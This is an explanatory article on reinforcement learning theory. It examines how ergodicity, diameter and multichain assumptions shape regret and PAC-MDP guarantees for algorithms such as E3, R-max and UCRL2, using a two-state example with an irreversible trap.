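# Ergodicity and diameter assumptions behind PAC-MDP and regret guarantees

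## What do regret, diameter and ergodicity mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error. An agent acts, sees what its environment does next, receives a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. It does not know at first how the environment works, so it has to experiment, and some experiments lose reward. Since the early 2000s, theorists have proved bounds on this loss for certain algorithms. Well-known examples are E3, by Kearns and Singh; R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz; and UCRL2, by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

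Most proofs of PAC-MDP and regret guarantees hold only for environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes. This condition is usually called ergodicity or finite diameter. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) objected that authors treat it as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own if it crashes while learning to fly.

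### The model, and a small example

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of S states, a set of A actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) of then landing in state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies are stationary, which means they assign each state a fixed action or a fixed probability distribution over actions. The theory mostly deals with finitely many states and actions, and with rewards between 0 and 1.

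The stay-or-try example illustrates most of the main points with two states, W and X. In W, the agent can choose "Stay", which gives a reward of 0.5 and keeps it in W, or "Try", which gives no reward on that step and moves it permanently to X. Each step in X gives a reward of 0 in the Bad version of the example and 1 in the Good version. The agent cannot tell which version it is in from anything that happens in W.

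### Discounted and average reward

Calling one policy better than another requires a way of adding up rewards. One can total them up to a fixed horizon, discount them, or average them over an unlimited future, the three conventions that Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, compare. The discounted value of a policy from state s is

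V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the expected value and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a reward 1,000 steps away for less than a hundredth of one per cent. In effect only a finite number of steps matter, as Jaksch and colleagues point out. The whole future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), here 100.

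Averaging has no such cut-off. The gain of a policy is its long-run reward per step,

g(s) = lim (1/T) · E[ r₁ + … + r_T ] as T grows without limit,

and g*(s) denotes the best gain that any policy achieves from s. A finite stretch of good or bad rewards leaves no trace in the gain. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then behaves perfectly has the same gain as one that never wasted any, provided that the waste did not put the better rewards out of reach.

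In the Bad version the best policy from W is to stay, so g*(W) = 0.5, while g*(X) = 0. In the Good version g*(W) = g*(X) = 1, because an agent in W can try once and collect 1 per step from then on. If "try" led by chance to one of several final states, the gain from trying in W would be the average of their gains, weighted by probability. For example, a 30% chance of a state that pays 1 and a 70% chance of one that pays 0 would give 0.3. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the general rule, which explains how different starting states can have different gains.

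Discounted and average reward measure an irreversible mistake very differently. With γ = 0.99, staying in W forever is worth 50 and staying in the Bad X is worth 0, so the mistake loses 50 units in total. Under average reward, it loses half a unit on every step forever. Discounting can also make it optimal to pass up a better state. In the Good version, trying X is worth γ/(1 − γ) and staying in W is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ below 0.5 does best to stay in W, even though X gives twice as much reward per step.

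### Diameter, bias and mixing time

Jaksch and colleagues proposed the diameter as a measure of how hard it is to get around in an MDP:

The diameter of a Markov decision process is D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies π of E[ steps from s to s′ under π ] ).

The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each start and destination. It does not depend on rewards. In both versions of stay-or-try, getting from W to X takes one step, but W cannot be reached from X, so D is infinite.

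Now suppose that the agent can leave X, returning to W with probability p on each step. The return takes 1/p steps on average, and no other journey takes longer, so D = 1/p. That is 100 steps for p = 0.01 and a million for p = 0.000001. A diameter of a million is mathematically very different from an infinite one, but it makes hardly any difference for an agent that will run for only 10,000 steps.

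The diameter can also be infinite without any danger, when the state space includes states that the agent can never reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives an example from the video game Breakout: a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture, but no sequence of moves produces it from a full wall.

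The finite stretches that the gain ignores reappear in the bias. The bias h(s) of a policy is the expected sum of (reward − gain) over all steps from s onwards, with an averaging procedure for cases where that sum oscillates. The difference between two biases is the advantage of starting in one state rather than in the other, and the bias span H is the largest such difference:

H = max over s of h(s) − min over s of h(s).

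In the Bad version with a return, the best policy stays in W and has a gain of 0.5. If the agent starts in X instead, it earns 0 rather than 0.5 per step for an average of 1/p steps, a shortfall of 0.5/p. So H = 1/(2p), or 50 when the diameter is 100.

Some proofs also use the mixing time, which is defined for a single policy, whereas the diameter uses the fastest policy for each pair of states. The mixing time is the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on where the agent is likely to be. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) sets the threshold at the point where the state probabilities differ from their long-run values by at most ½ in total.

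### Regret

Regret measures what learning costs while it is going on. It compares the learner with an agent that knows everything in advance, as Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, explain:

Regret(T) = T·g* − (r₁ + … + r_T).

The first term approximates the all-knowing agent's expected total reward. In the communicating environments that Boone and Maillard study, the two differ by at most a constant, however large T becomes. If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per step shrinks towards zero and the learner converges to optimal play. Where the best gain depends on the state, g* is the best gain from the learner's starting state.

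In the Bad version with p = 0.01, one "try" adds 0.5 to the regret on the step itself and another 0.5 on each of the about 100 steps the agent then spends in X. The expected total is 50.5, and the agent then continues from W. With p = 0, the agent never leaves X, so its regret keeps growing by 0.5 per step.

Jaksch and colleagues contrast their definition of regret with that of Strehl and Littman, who compared the learner with an optimal policy in the states that the learner had visited. This is regret along the learner's own path, and the two measures can differ greatly. Jaksch and colleagues take the extreme case of γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward then has zero regret along its own path, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards.

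### From ergodic to multichain

An agent following a fixed stationary policy in a finite MDP eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, called a recurrent class of that policy. States that the agent eventually stops visiting are transient. Theorists classify MDPs by the recurrent classes their policies can produce and the paths between states those policies allow.

| Class | Condition | Example |
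|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps visiting every state | Two states; each action leads to either of them with a probability of at least 10% |
| Unichain | Every policy has one recurrent class, plus possibly some transient states | The same two states after a start-up state that never recurs |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | Two rooms with a door that opens from both sides |
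| Weakly communicating | One closed set of states that communicate with each other, plus possibly states that are transient under every policy | The same two rooms at the bottom of a chute |
| Multichain | None; this is the general case | A room with a one-way door that the agent may use or leave alone |

Neither the unichain class nor the communicating class contains the other, but both lie inside the weakly communicating class, as Zurek and colleagues note. The two-room environment is communicating but not unichain, because an agent whose policy is to stay where it is will remain in whichever room it starts in. The environment with the start-up state is unichain but not communicating. The multichain class formally contains all the others, so the label "multichain" is informative only for an MDP that is not weakly communicating.

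The Bad version of stay-or-try is such an MDP. Under the policy "stay", W is one recurrent class and X is another. No policy leads from X to W, so the MDP is not communicating. It is not weakly communicating either, because W would have to be transient under every policy, and an agent that stays in W never leaves. The Good version is harmless, but it has the same transitions and so falls into the same class. If X returns to W with some probability p above zero, the example becomes both communicating and unichain. It is still not ergodic, because an agent that always stays in W never visits X again.

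A trap is a state or set of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and in which the best long-run reward is lower than outside. Weakly communicating MDPs can contain one-way passages like the chute, but they have no traps because the best gain is the same from every state, so a wrong turn loses only a finite amount of reward. Traps first appear in the last, wider class of MDPs. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, mention a machine that descends a slope too steep to climb again, and one that takes a risky route and damages its components. They consider such irreversibility pervasive in real systems.

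Bartlett and Tewari (2009), in *REGAL*, observed that no regret guarantee can cover all MDPs, because the agent may end up in a state from which it can't reach the highest-reward states. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) credits them with observing that weakly communicating MDPs are the most general class in which a learner with a single stream of experience can be sure of finding an optimal policy.

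### The several senses of "ergodic"

Papers define "ergodic" differently, so readers need to check the definition in each one. Jaksch and colleagues use it for MDPs in which any policy reaches every state after enough steps. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, also require the process to be aperiodic, meaning that returns to a state do not occur only at multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. A process that alternates between two states on every step meets Jaksch and colleagues' definition but is not aperiodic. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) treats "recurrent" and "ergodic" as synonyms and requires a single recurrent class under every deterministic policy, which, read literally, is the unichain condition. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies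 the word to individual states that can recur infinitely often, not to whole MDPs.

The sense of "ergodic" most likely to mislead comes from the literature on safe exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if a suitable policy leads from any state to any other, or informally if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This is the communicating condition, which is weaker than strict ergodicity because the strict sense requires every policy to connect the states. Stay-or-try with a return is therefore ergodic for Moldovan and Abbeel but not for Jaksch and colleagues. When a safety paper describes the world as non-ergodic, it usually means that the weaker condition fails, which is a more serious problem than failing only the strict one.

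### One life, or many

Whether a trap matters also depends on how the learner gets its data. Tuynman and colleagues distinguish learning with a generative model from learning online. A generative model is a kind of simulator that lets the learner pick any state and action and see what happens next. In the online setting, the learner picks only the action, and its earlier actions and the environment's dynamics determine the state. Stay-or-try is trivial with a generative model, because the learner can query the reward at X once before deciding. An online learner has to go to X to find out the reward.

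Many simulators offer something in between, a reset to the starting position. Games and other episodic tasks work like this, and Fruit and colleagues point out that such a reset satisfies their requirement that the learner begin in a set of states that communicate with each other. In effect, the reset adds a road from X back to W. If it comes every 100 steps, a "try" in the Bad version loses at most 50 units of reward. Without resets, one run may never supply data from all the parts of a multichain MDP that matter, so Yu and Heidt allow for several runs, possibly by several agents. This helps when there are several copies of the system, such as several helicopters. Zurek and colleagues note that in robotics, education and healthcare there may be no simulator at all, and collecting data can be expensive or dangerous.

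### What a guarantee promises

A learning guarantee typically states that, for every MDP in a class, the regret after T steps stays below some bound with probability at least 1 − δ. For UCRL2 the bound grows as D·S·√(A·T), apart from a logarithmic factor. Other guarantees concern the policy that the algorithm returns. Tuynman and colleagues call an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if it has at most a δ probability of stopping and returning a policy whose gain from some state is more than ε below optimal. A PAC-MDP guarantee instead limits the number of steps on which the learner's policy is more than ε below optimal, measured from the learner's current state.

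These theorems are attractive because nobody has to know in advance which MDP in the class the agent will face. The small probability δ covers unlucky data, such as a run of untypical transitions that makes a poor action look good, but not the chance that the environment lies outside the class. For example, if a theorem assumes that the agent can always return to any state it has left, setting δ to one in a million gives no protection against a transition that makes return impossible.

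## How do E3 and R-max turn repeated visits into a guarantee?

Fiechter (1994), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first polynomial bound on learning in an unknown MDP by assuming that the learner can end its current run and restart from a fixed initial state. With high probability, the learner finds a policy whose value from that state is within ε of optimal, in time polynomial in the number of states and the other parameters. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, credit Fiechter with the first proof that efficient learning is possible.

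Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, set out to do without the button. Their algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), learns from a single unbroken run. The agent can gather repeated trials even though nothing ever brings it back to the start. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, explain that any sufficiently long run visits some state many times, and that state can be treated as a starting state after the fact. In the Bad version of stay-or-try, that state may well be X.

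### What E3 competes with

Under average reward, even the best policy may take a long time to approach its long-run average. Kearns and Singh illustrate this with an example that has two states and one action. The agent earns nothing in the first state, and on each step it has a small probability Δ of moving to the second, where it earns a high reward forever. No learning algorithm can speed this up, so a fair test has to allow at least about 1/Δ steps.

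Kearns and Singh classify policies by how quickly their expected average reward approaches its long-run value, the gain. A policy's ε-return mixing time is the smallest T such that, from every starting state, its expected average reward over any horizon of at least T steps is within ε of its gain. This is a weaker requirement than the usual mixing time, because only the reward has to settle, not the probability of being in each state. For a given T, E3 is compared with the best policy whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. With probability at least 1 − δ, E3's actual average reward comes within ε of that policy's gain after a number of steps polynomial in S, T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the largest reward.

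If X leads back to W with probability p = 0.01 per step in the Bad version of stay-or-try, the policy "stay" has a gain of 0.5 from both states. But an agent that starts in X earns nothing for about 100 steps, and its expected average reward reaches 0.4 only after about 500 steps. So for ε = 0.1, the mixing time of "stay" is about 500 steps. For p = 0.000001, it is about five million.

The main proof assumes a unichain MDP, in which the best gain is the same from every state. Kearns and Singh remark that a learner in that setting can recover from its "youthful mistakes", meaning low reward early on. Early losses fade from a long average only while the learner can still reach the better rewards. In the Bad version without a return, a single "try" makes those rewards unreachable.

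Discounting rules out this kind of recovery, since early rewards weigh the most. For the discounted case, Kearns and Singh require only that the learner at some point have a policy that is near-optimal from its current state, with discounting restarted from there.

### How the algorithm runs

In a state it does not yet know well, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering. The agent records the average reward and how often each action led to each next state. After m visits, the state counts as known and the agent stops wandering there.

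Balanced wandering already depends on the agent being able to return to a state it has left. To compare two actions in the same state, the agent has to take one, see where it leads, and return to take the other.

The size of m follows from the accuracy that the rest of the proof requires. Suppose that every estimated probability and reward is within α of its true value. These errors can pile up over T steps, and the Simulation Lemma of Kearns and Singh limits the total by separating rare transitions from common ones. Transitions with a probability below √α add little to the T-step return, because the agent hardly ever makes them. For the others, an error of α is a relative error of at most √α per step. An α of about (ε/(S·T·G))², where G is the largest possible T-step return, keeps the total error in the return below ε. Since the error of an observed frequency shrinks with the square root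 of the number of observations, m has to be of the order of 1/α²:

m ≈ (S·T·G/ε)⁴,

apart from constants, a logarithm and the variance of the rewards.

Stay-or-try with p = 0.01 has S = 2, T = 500 and G = 1, so for ε = 0.1 the formula gives 10¹⁶ visits to W. The agent follows half of them with "try", so it must return from X about 5 × 10¹⁵ times. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to tighten their bounds, and they concede that the figures are far too large to establish practical relevance. But the proof does depend on these returns. With p = 0, the agent never returns from X. E3 takes an untested action on its second visit to W at the latest, so it enters X on the first or second step, and W never becomes known.

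The agent uses its records to build a model of the known states, plus one extra state that represents all the others. Every transition that leaves the known states leads to the extra state, which gives no reward and has no exit. When the agent reaches a known state, it computes two T-step policies in this model. The exploitation policy collects the most reward. The exploration policy has the best chance of reaching the extra state, and the agent finds it by the same calculation, with reward only in that state.

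If the exploitation policy comes within ε/2 of the target return, the agent follows it for T steps. Otherwise it follows the exploration policy for T steps. Whenever either policy takes the agent outside the known states, it goes back to balanced wandering. In the discounted case, E3 instead halts once it has a good enough exploitation policy and outputs that policy and the current state.

E3 has no policy for returning safely from unknown to known states. Bossens and Bishop (2021) point out this gap in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* and add an "escape" policy to fill it. Their environments have a limited diameter, so a way back always exists.

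### The Explore or Exploit Lemma

The agent would get stuck if it had neither a good exploitation policy nor a decent chance of finding something new. The Explore or Exploit Lemma rules this out. Let U* be the best T-step return that any policy can achieve in the real environment from the agent's current, known state. Then at least one of these statements is true:

- Some policy in the known-state model has a T-step return of at least U* − ε/2.
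- Some policy leaves the known states within T steps with a probability of at least ε/(2G).

The proof takes the truly optimal T-step policy and splits its expected return between runs that stay in the known states and runs that leave them. If the runs that stay contribute less than U* − ε/2, the runs that leave must contribute more than ε/2. No run returns more than G, so the probability of leaving must exceed ε/(2G).

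Suppose that in stay-or-try with p = 0.01 the agent knows X but not yet W. It can earn at most 0 within the known states, while the best 500-step return from X is about 0.4, so exploitation fails. The lemma then guarantees an exploration policy that succeeds at least 5% of the time. The agent's actual probability of getting back to W within 500 steps is over 99%.

The polynomial bound comes from counting steps of balanced wandering. Each successful exploration leads to at least one such step. No state can account for more than m of them, so after S·m steps of balanced wandering every state is known. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε/(2G), so about (G/ε)·S·m·log(S/δ) attempts of T steps each are enough. In the undiscounted case, Kearns and Singh multiply the total by a further G/ε because the agent must exploit long enough to outweigh its poor early returns.

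Counting visits does not require the agent to return to any particular state, because every step adds a visit to some state. The lemma also holds in every finite MDP, with or without traps, because it compares policies only from the agent's current state. The unichain assumption matters when Kearns and Singh extend that comparison to the whole run. If the best gain is the same from every state, an agent that nearly achieves the best gain from its current state also nearly achieves the best gain available from its starting state.

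In the Bad version without a return, these two standards differ. Once X is known, no policy leads out of it, and the agent satisfies the first statement of the lemma with a return of 0. That is the best available from X, but the agent could have had 0.5 from W.

### Exploring before exploiting

As described so far, E3 must know the target return in advance to tell whether its exploitation policy is good enough. Kearns and Singh remove this requirement by reversing the order of the tests. When the agent reaches a known state, it first computes its chance of leaving the known states within T steps. If this chance exceeds ε/(2G), it explores. Otherwise, the lemma guarantees that its exploitation policy is near-optimal, so it exploits.

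Kearns and Singh call this bias towards exploration safe, meaning that the guarantee still holds. They point out that the agent now explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it starts exploiting. With ε = 0.1 and G = 1, a 5% chance of reaching an unknown state is enough to make it explore, however high a return it could get from the states it already knows. If one of the unknown states is a trap, the rule treats it like the others.

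For practical use they suggest exploring less often, for example with probability 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken so far. The agent may then collect much more reward while it learns. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so an agent that runs forever and always has an unexplored exit within reach will eventually take it. The schedule can keep the agent out of a trap for a long time, but not forever.

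The agent doesn't need to know T either. It can run the algorithm for T = 1, then for T = 2, and so on, until T exceeds the target policy's mixing time. This again relies on recovery, since later rounds have to make up for earlier losses.

### When the starting state matters

At the end of their paper, Kearns and Singh adapt their result to multichain MDPs with what they call "a small and necessary change" to what one can expect of a learner. The algorithm does not change, and neither does the guarantee for discounted reward, because that guarantee concerns only the state in which the algorithm halts.

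For average reward, they offer two new targets. The first requires only that, after polynomially many steps, the learner be in a state for which it has a near-optimal policy. A learner in the Bad X meets this target because every policy is optimal there.

The second target keeps a single number for the learner to match, but calculates it differently:

opt = max over policies π of ( min over starting states s of the gain of π from s ),

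where the maximum covers the policies that mix within T steps. Each policy thus counts only for what it earns from its worst starting state. For stay-or-try, with ε = 0.1 and T at least 500, the results are:

| Version | Gain of "stay" from W and from X | Gain of "try" from W and from X | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, X returns to W with p = 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad, no return | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
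| Good, no return | 0.5 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

If the agent can't leave the trap, the target in the Bad version falls to the trap's value. If X gave a reward of 0.2 per step, the target would be 0.2. This is because the target is a minimum over starting states, including those inside the trap, where no policy can earn more than the trap allows. The agent's actual distance from the trap at the start makes no difference. A single trap with zero reward lowers the target to 0, even if the environment has a million good states.

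The guarantee changes abruptly at p = 0. As p shrinks towards 0, the target stays at 0.5 but the policy "stay" takes longer and longer to mix, so the guarantee requires recovery but allows more and more time for it. Kearns and Singh's revised definition of mixing compares a policy's return with its own gain from the same starting state. At p = 0, "stay" therefore mixes in a single step, because it earns exactly 0.5 from W and exactly 0 from X. The target drops to 0, and an agent that has just fallen into X meets it immediately, although its regret keeps growing.

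### R-max

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced E3's explicit choice between exploring and exploiting with optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if the environment were the most rewarding one consistent with the data so far. Researchers had long used this as a rule of thumb, and Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to justify it formally.

The R-max agent always has a complete model of its environment, though the initial model isn't based on data. The model contains the real states and a fictitious one, where every step gives the largest possible reward, R_max, forever. At first, every action in every real state also gives R_max and leads directly to the fictitious state. The agent computes the best T-step policy in this model and follows it for T steps, or until it has enough data to mark another action as known. It then replaces the initial entry for that action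 with the observed frequencies and plans again.

The threshold applies to each action in each state separately:

K₁ = max( ⌈(4·S·T·R_max/ε)³⌉, ⌈−6·ln³(δ/(6·S·A²))⌉ ) + 1.

A appears squared because Brafman and Tennenholtz designed the algorithm for games in which an opponent also chooses an action. An MDP is the special case where the opponent has only one action. For stay-or-try with p = 0.01, T = 500, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 6.4 × 10¹³ and the second is about 1,900. The first term is a third power where E3 has a fourth, but the agent still has to come back from state X trillions of times.

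Rewards in the fictitious model are never lower than the real ones, so the model's best policy has a return in the model at least as high as the optimal policy's real return. Assume for the moment that the model is exact wherever the agent has enough data. Then the chosen policy's real return can fall short of its return in the model only on runs that reach an unknown action, and by at most R_max on each. If the probability of such runs is below α/R_max, the policy's real return is within α of the optimum. Otherwise, the agent reaches unknown actions often enough to learn at a good rate. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this the implicit explore or exploit property. The agent cannot tell in advance which of the two it is doing, and the proof does not require it to.

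The rest is the same counting argument as for E3. The agent has finitely many actions to learn about and needs K₁ observations of each, and later reward makes up for what it lost while learning.

In stay-or-try, R-max chooses "try" after its first T steps at the latest. By then it has recorded a reward of 0.5 for staying, while its model still assigns 1 to the untested action. In the Bad version without a return, R-max observes the result of "try" only once, so the action never reaches the threshold number of observations.

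### The ergodicity assumption in R-max

The two central assumptions that Brafman and Tennenholtz list are that the agent recognises the state it is in and that it knows R_max in advance. Neither assumption concerns reachability. Brafman and Tennenholtz instead deal with traps by defining a policy's value as its lowest value over all starting states, which is in effect the second of Kearns and Singh's multichain targets.

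They use an example to answer the possible objection that this makes the task too easy. Suppose one action in a state is optimal and any other leads to a state of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge has to try the actions and compare them to find the optimal one, so it can learn to behave well only in states it can visit many times.

The two versions of stay-or-try support this argument because they look identical from W. An agent that never tries ends up with 0.5 instead of 1 in the Good version, and one that tries ends up with 0 instead of 0.5 in the Bad version, so no algorithm can match the best gain from W in both. The argument justifies a lower standard for judging learners that start with no knowledge, but it doesn't reduce the agent's loss.

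Brafman and Tennenholtz then suggest looking at sets of states in which it is "not too hard to get to any other state", a condition they attribute to Kearns and Singh as the "ergodicity assumption". This wording describes a communicating MDP, but their formal condition, irreducibility, is stricter because it requires every state to be reachable from every other under any fixed deterministic strategies. For an MDP, this is ergodicity in the strict sense, and they state that Kearns and Singh used precisely this property.

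Kearns and Singh assumed only a unichain MDP, and they warn that this does not imply that every policy will eventually visit every state. Brafman and Tennenholtz's theorem covers all finite games of the kind they study, not just irreducible ones, though they believe their results to be "primarily interesting" for irreducible games. The R-max guarantee therefore does not rest on an ergodicity assumption that a trap would violate. The theorem remains true in an environment with a trap, but the return it guarantees may be no higher than the trap's value.

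In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) later analyzed a modified R-max without mixing times, instead counting the steps on which the learner is not near-optimal from its current state.

### Learning from a single run since then

Recent papers on E3's setting mostly state their reachability conditions explicitly. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) assumes a finite diameter, allows neither resets nor a generative model, and requires the learner to find a policy that is near-optimal from every starting state. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for weakly communicating MDPs, which can contain one-way passages but not traps.

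Yu and Heidt cover multichain MDPs, but their algorithm starts with the transition graph, which shows where each action can lead. The algorithm uses the graph to divide the environment into transient states and regions within which the agent can return to any state it leaves, then learns inside each region by standard methods. In stay-or-try, the agent could see from the graph that "try" is irreversible before taking it, but could not learn X's reward that way.

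## Can an agent in a trap still satisfy a PAC-MDP guarantee?

Kearns and Singh's guarantee for discounted reward concerns only the state in which E3 halts. Kakade's definition of 2003 covers every step of an unbroken run, and it became the usual basis for PAC-MDP guarantees. As Strehl and colleagues restate it, the sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps t on which

V_alg(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

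Let s_t be the agent's state on step t, and V*(s_t) the value of the optimal policy from that state. V_alg(s_t) is the discounted reward the learning algorithm can expect from then on, including the gains and losses from its future exploration. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which V_alg(s_t) is more than ε below V*(s_t) stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

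The PAC-MDP inequality compares the value of the agent's policy with the optimal value, both measured from the current state s_t. It does not include the state where the agent began or the reward it could have earned from there. Once the agent has entered a trap, the inequality therefore compares it only with the best policy inside that trap.

### Bounds without a diameter

For R-max, Strehl and colleagues give a bound of the order of

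S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

leaving out logarithmic factors. For Delayed Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly and builds no model of the environment, the bound is of the order of SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). Neither contains a diameter or a mixing time. Strehl and colleagues count this as an advantage over regret bounds, because such quantities may be hard to determine in advance.

A proof in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) shows why a PAC-MDP bound can leave out the diameter. The paper's algorithm, MBIE-EB, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action, and the bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent needs on the order of m = S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) observations of an action in a given state before it counts as known, and rewards more than about L = 1/(1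 − γ) steps away hardly matter.

The explore-or-exploit argument behind E3 and R-max then applies again. If the agent has less than roughly an ε(1 − γ) chance of reaching an unknown action within L steps, it is already near-optimal from where it stands. Otherwise it may be making a mistake, but it has a fair prospect of collecting one of the S·A·m observations it can ever need. The number of possible mistakes is therefore about

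S·A·m × L/(ε(1 − γ)) = S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶),

the same order as for R-max.

This argument does not require the agent to complete its observations. Once a trap cuts the agent off from part of the environment, the actions there can stay unknown forever without causing another mistake.

Later work tightened the bounds but kept the same comparison. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves an upper bound of order SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) for MDPs in which each action has at most two possible next states, and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. For stay-or-try with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the three formulas give about 8 × 10¹² steps for R-max, 4 × 10¹⁶ for Delayed Q-learning and 4 × 10⁶ for Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm.

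### A successful agent in a trap

In the Bad version with γ = 0.99, staying in W forever is optimal and worth 50. If an agent tries on its first step, its value on that step is 0, which is 50 below the optimum, so the step counts as a mistake. From the second step on, the agent is in X, where every policy is worth 0, so no later step counts as a mistake.

The agent has made one mistake in the PAC-MDP sense. It has also lost everything it could have earned.

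R-max would count more mistakes if X had a way out, because without one it can make the mistake only once. With a return probability of 0.01 per step, it would go back to W and choose "try" again until it had enough observations of that action, and each attempt would count as a mistake.

An agent that falls at once makes fewer PAC-MDP mistakes than one that first collects reward in W. Suppose the agent stays in W for 999 steps, collecting 499.5 units of reward, then tries on step 1,000 and falls. V_alg accounts for the algorithm's future actions, so the coming fall lowers it in advance. When k steps of staying remain before the attempt, the agent's value is 50·0.99ᵏ below the optimum. For ε = 1, this counts as a mistake for every k up to 389, so the agent makes 390 mistakes, on steps 611 to 1,000. The first 610 steps count as near-optimal because discounting shrinks the distant loss to less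 than 1.

Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't limit when the counted steps occur or how poorly the algorithm acts on them. With γ = 0.99, a single counted step can involve a shortfall of up to 100, so losing a coin and crashing a helicopter can each count as one mistake. Leaving the timing open is reasonable because, as Strehl and Littman explain, an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will make mistakes when it gets there.

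An agent that always stays in W does not satisfy the definition either. It makes no mistakes in the Bad version, but in the Good version the optimal value in W is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and staying is worth only 50, so the agent falls 49 short on every step, forever. An algorithm with a PAC-MDP guarantee that covers both versions must therefore try in the Good version with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the two versions look identical from W, it is just as likely to try in the Bad version and fall into the trap.

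Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, noticed the same feature while designing an algorithm that avoids dangerous actions, which they mark with negative rewards. They call a region a "True Safe Island" if an agent can stay there safely but cannot safely return. In the Bad version, X is such an island because its reward is 0. They point out that an agent can enter one and still be PAC-MDP optimal, because even the best safe policy would have to stay there once inside.

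A "False Safe Island" does endanger the guarantee. It has a safe exit that the agent has not yet confirmed to be safe. Suppose X had an action that led straight back to W, but the agent never used it. The optimal value in X would then be 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, and the agent would make a mistake on every step it spent there, so its PAC-MDP mistake count would be higher than if X had no exit.

### Discounted regret along the learner's own path

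Regret along the learner's own path weighs mistakes by their size instead of only counting them, but it gives the same result, because it compares the learner with the best it could do from its current state. Jaksch and colleagues used the extreme case of γ = 0 to distinguish this measure from their own, and the same case applies to the Good version of stay-or-try. Staying gives an immediate reward of 0.5 and trying gives none, so an agent that always stays has zero regret along its own path, even though it receives 0.5 less reward per step than an agent in X. Jaksch and colleagues also found adding up the shortfalls in all visited states somewhat contrary to the idea of discounting, because every step then counts the same.

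Later authors nevertheless adopted such sums, for runs that nobody restarts. Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, argued that the best long-run average is an unfair standard for a short run. In their example, a poor region and a rich region lie N steps apart, and each step of the crossing costs one unit. An agent with fewer than N steps left has no reason to set out. They proposed a measure called γ-regret:

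γ-regret(T) = sum over t ≤ T of [ (1 − γ)·V*(s_t) − r_t ].

The factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into a reward per step. For the agent that tries at once in the Bad version, the first term is 0.01 × 50 − 0 = 0.5 and all later terms are 0, so its γ-regret remains 0.5 however long it stays in X.

He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, instead sum V*(s_t) − V_alg(s_t), which gives 50 for the first step and 0 afterwards. They prove an upper bound on this sum of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithms for large enough T. However, they note that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and have no restart to get it out. They argue that guarantees on regret and on sample complexity are therefore both "not sufficient to ensure a good policy being learned", which they consider a fundamental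 limitation of learning online in discounted MDPs.

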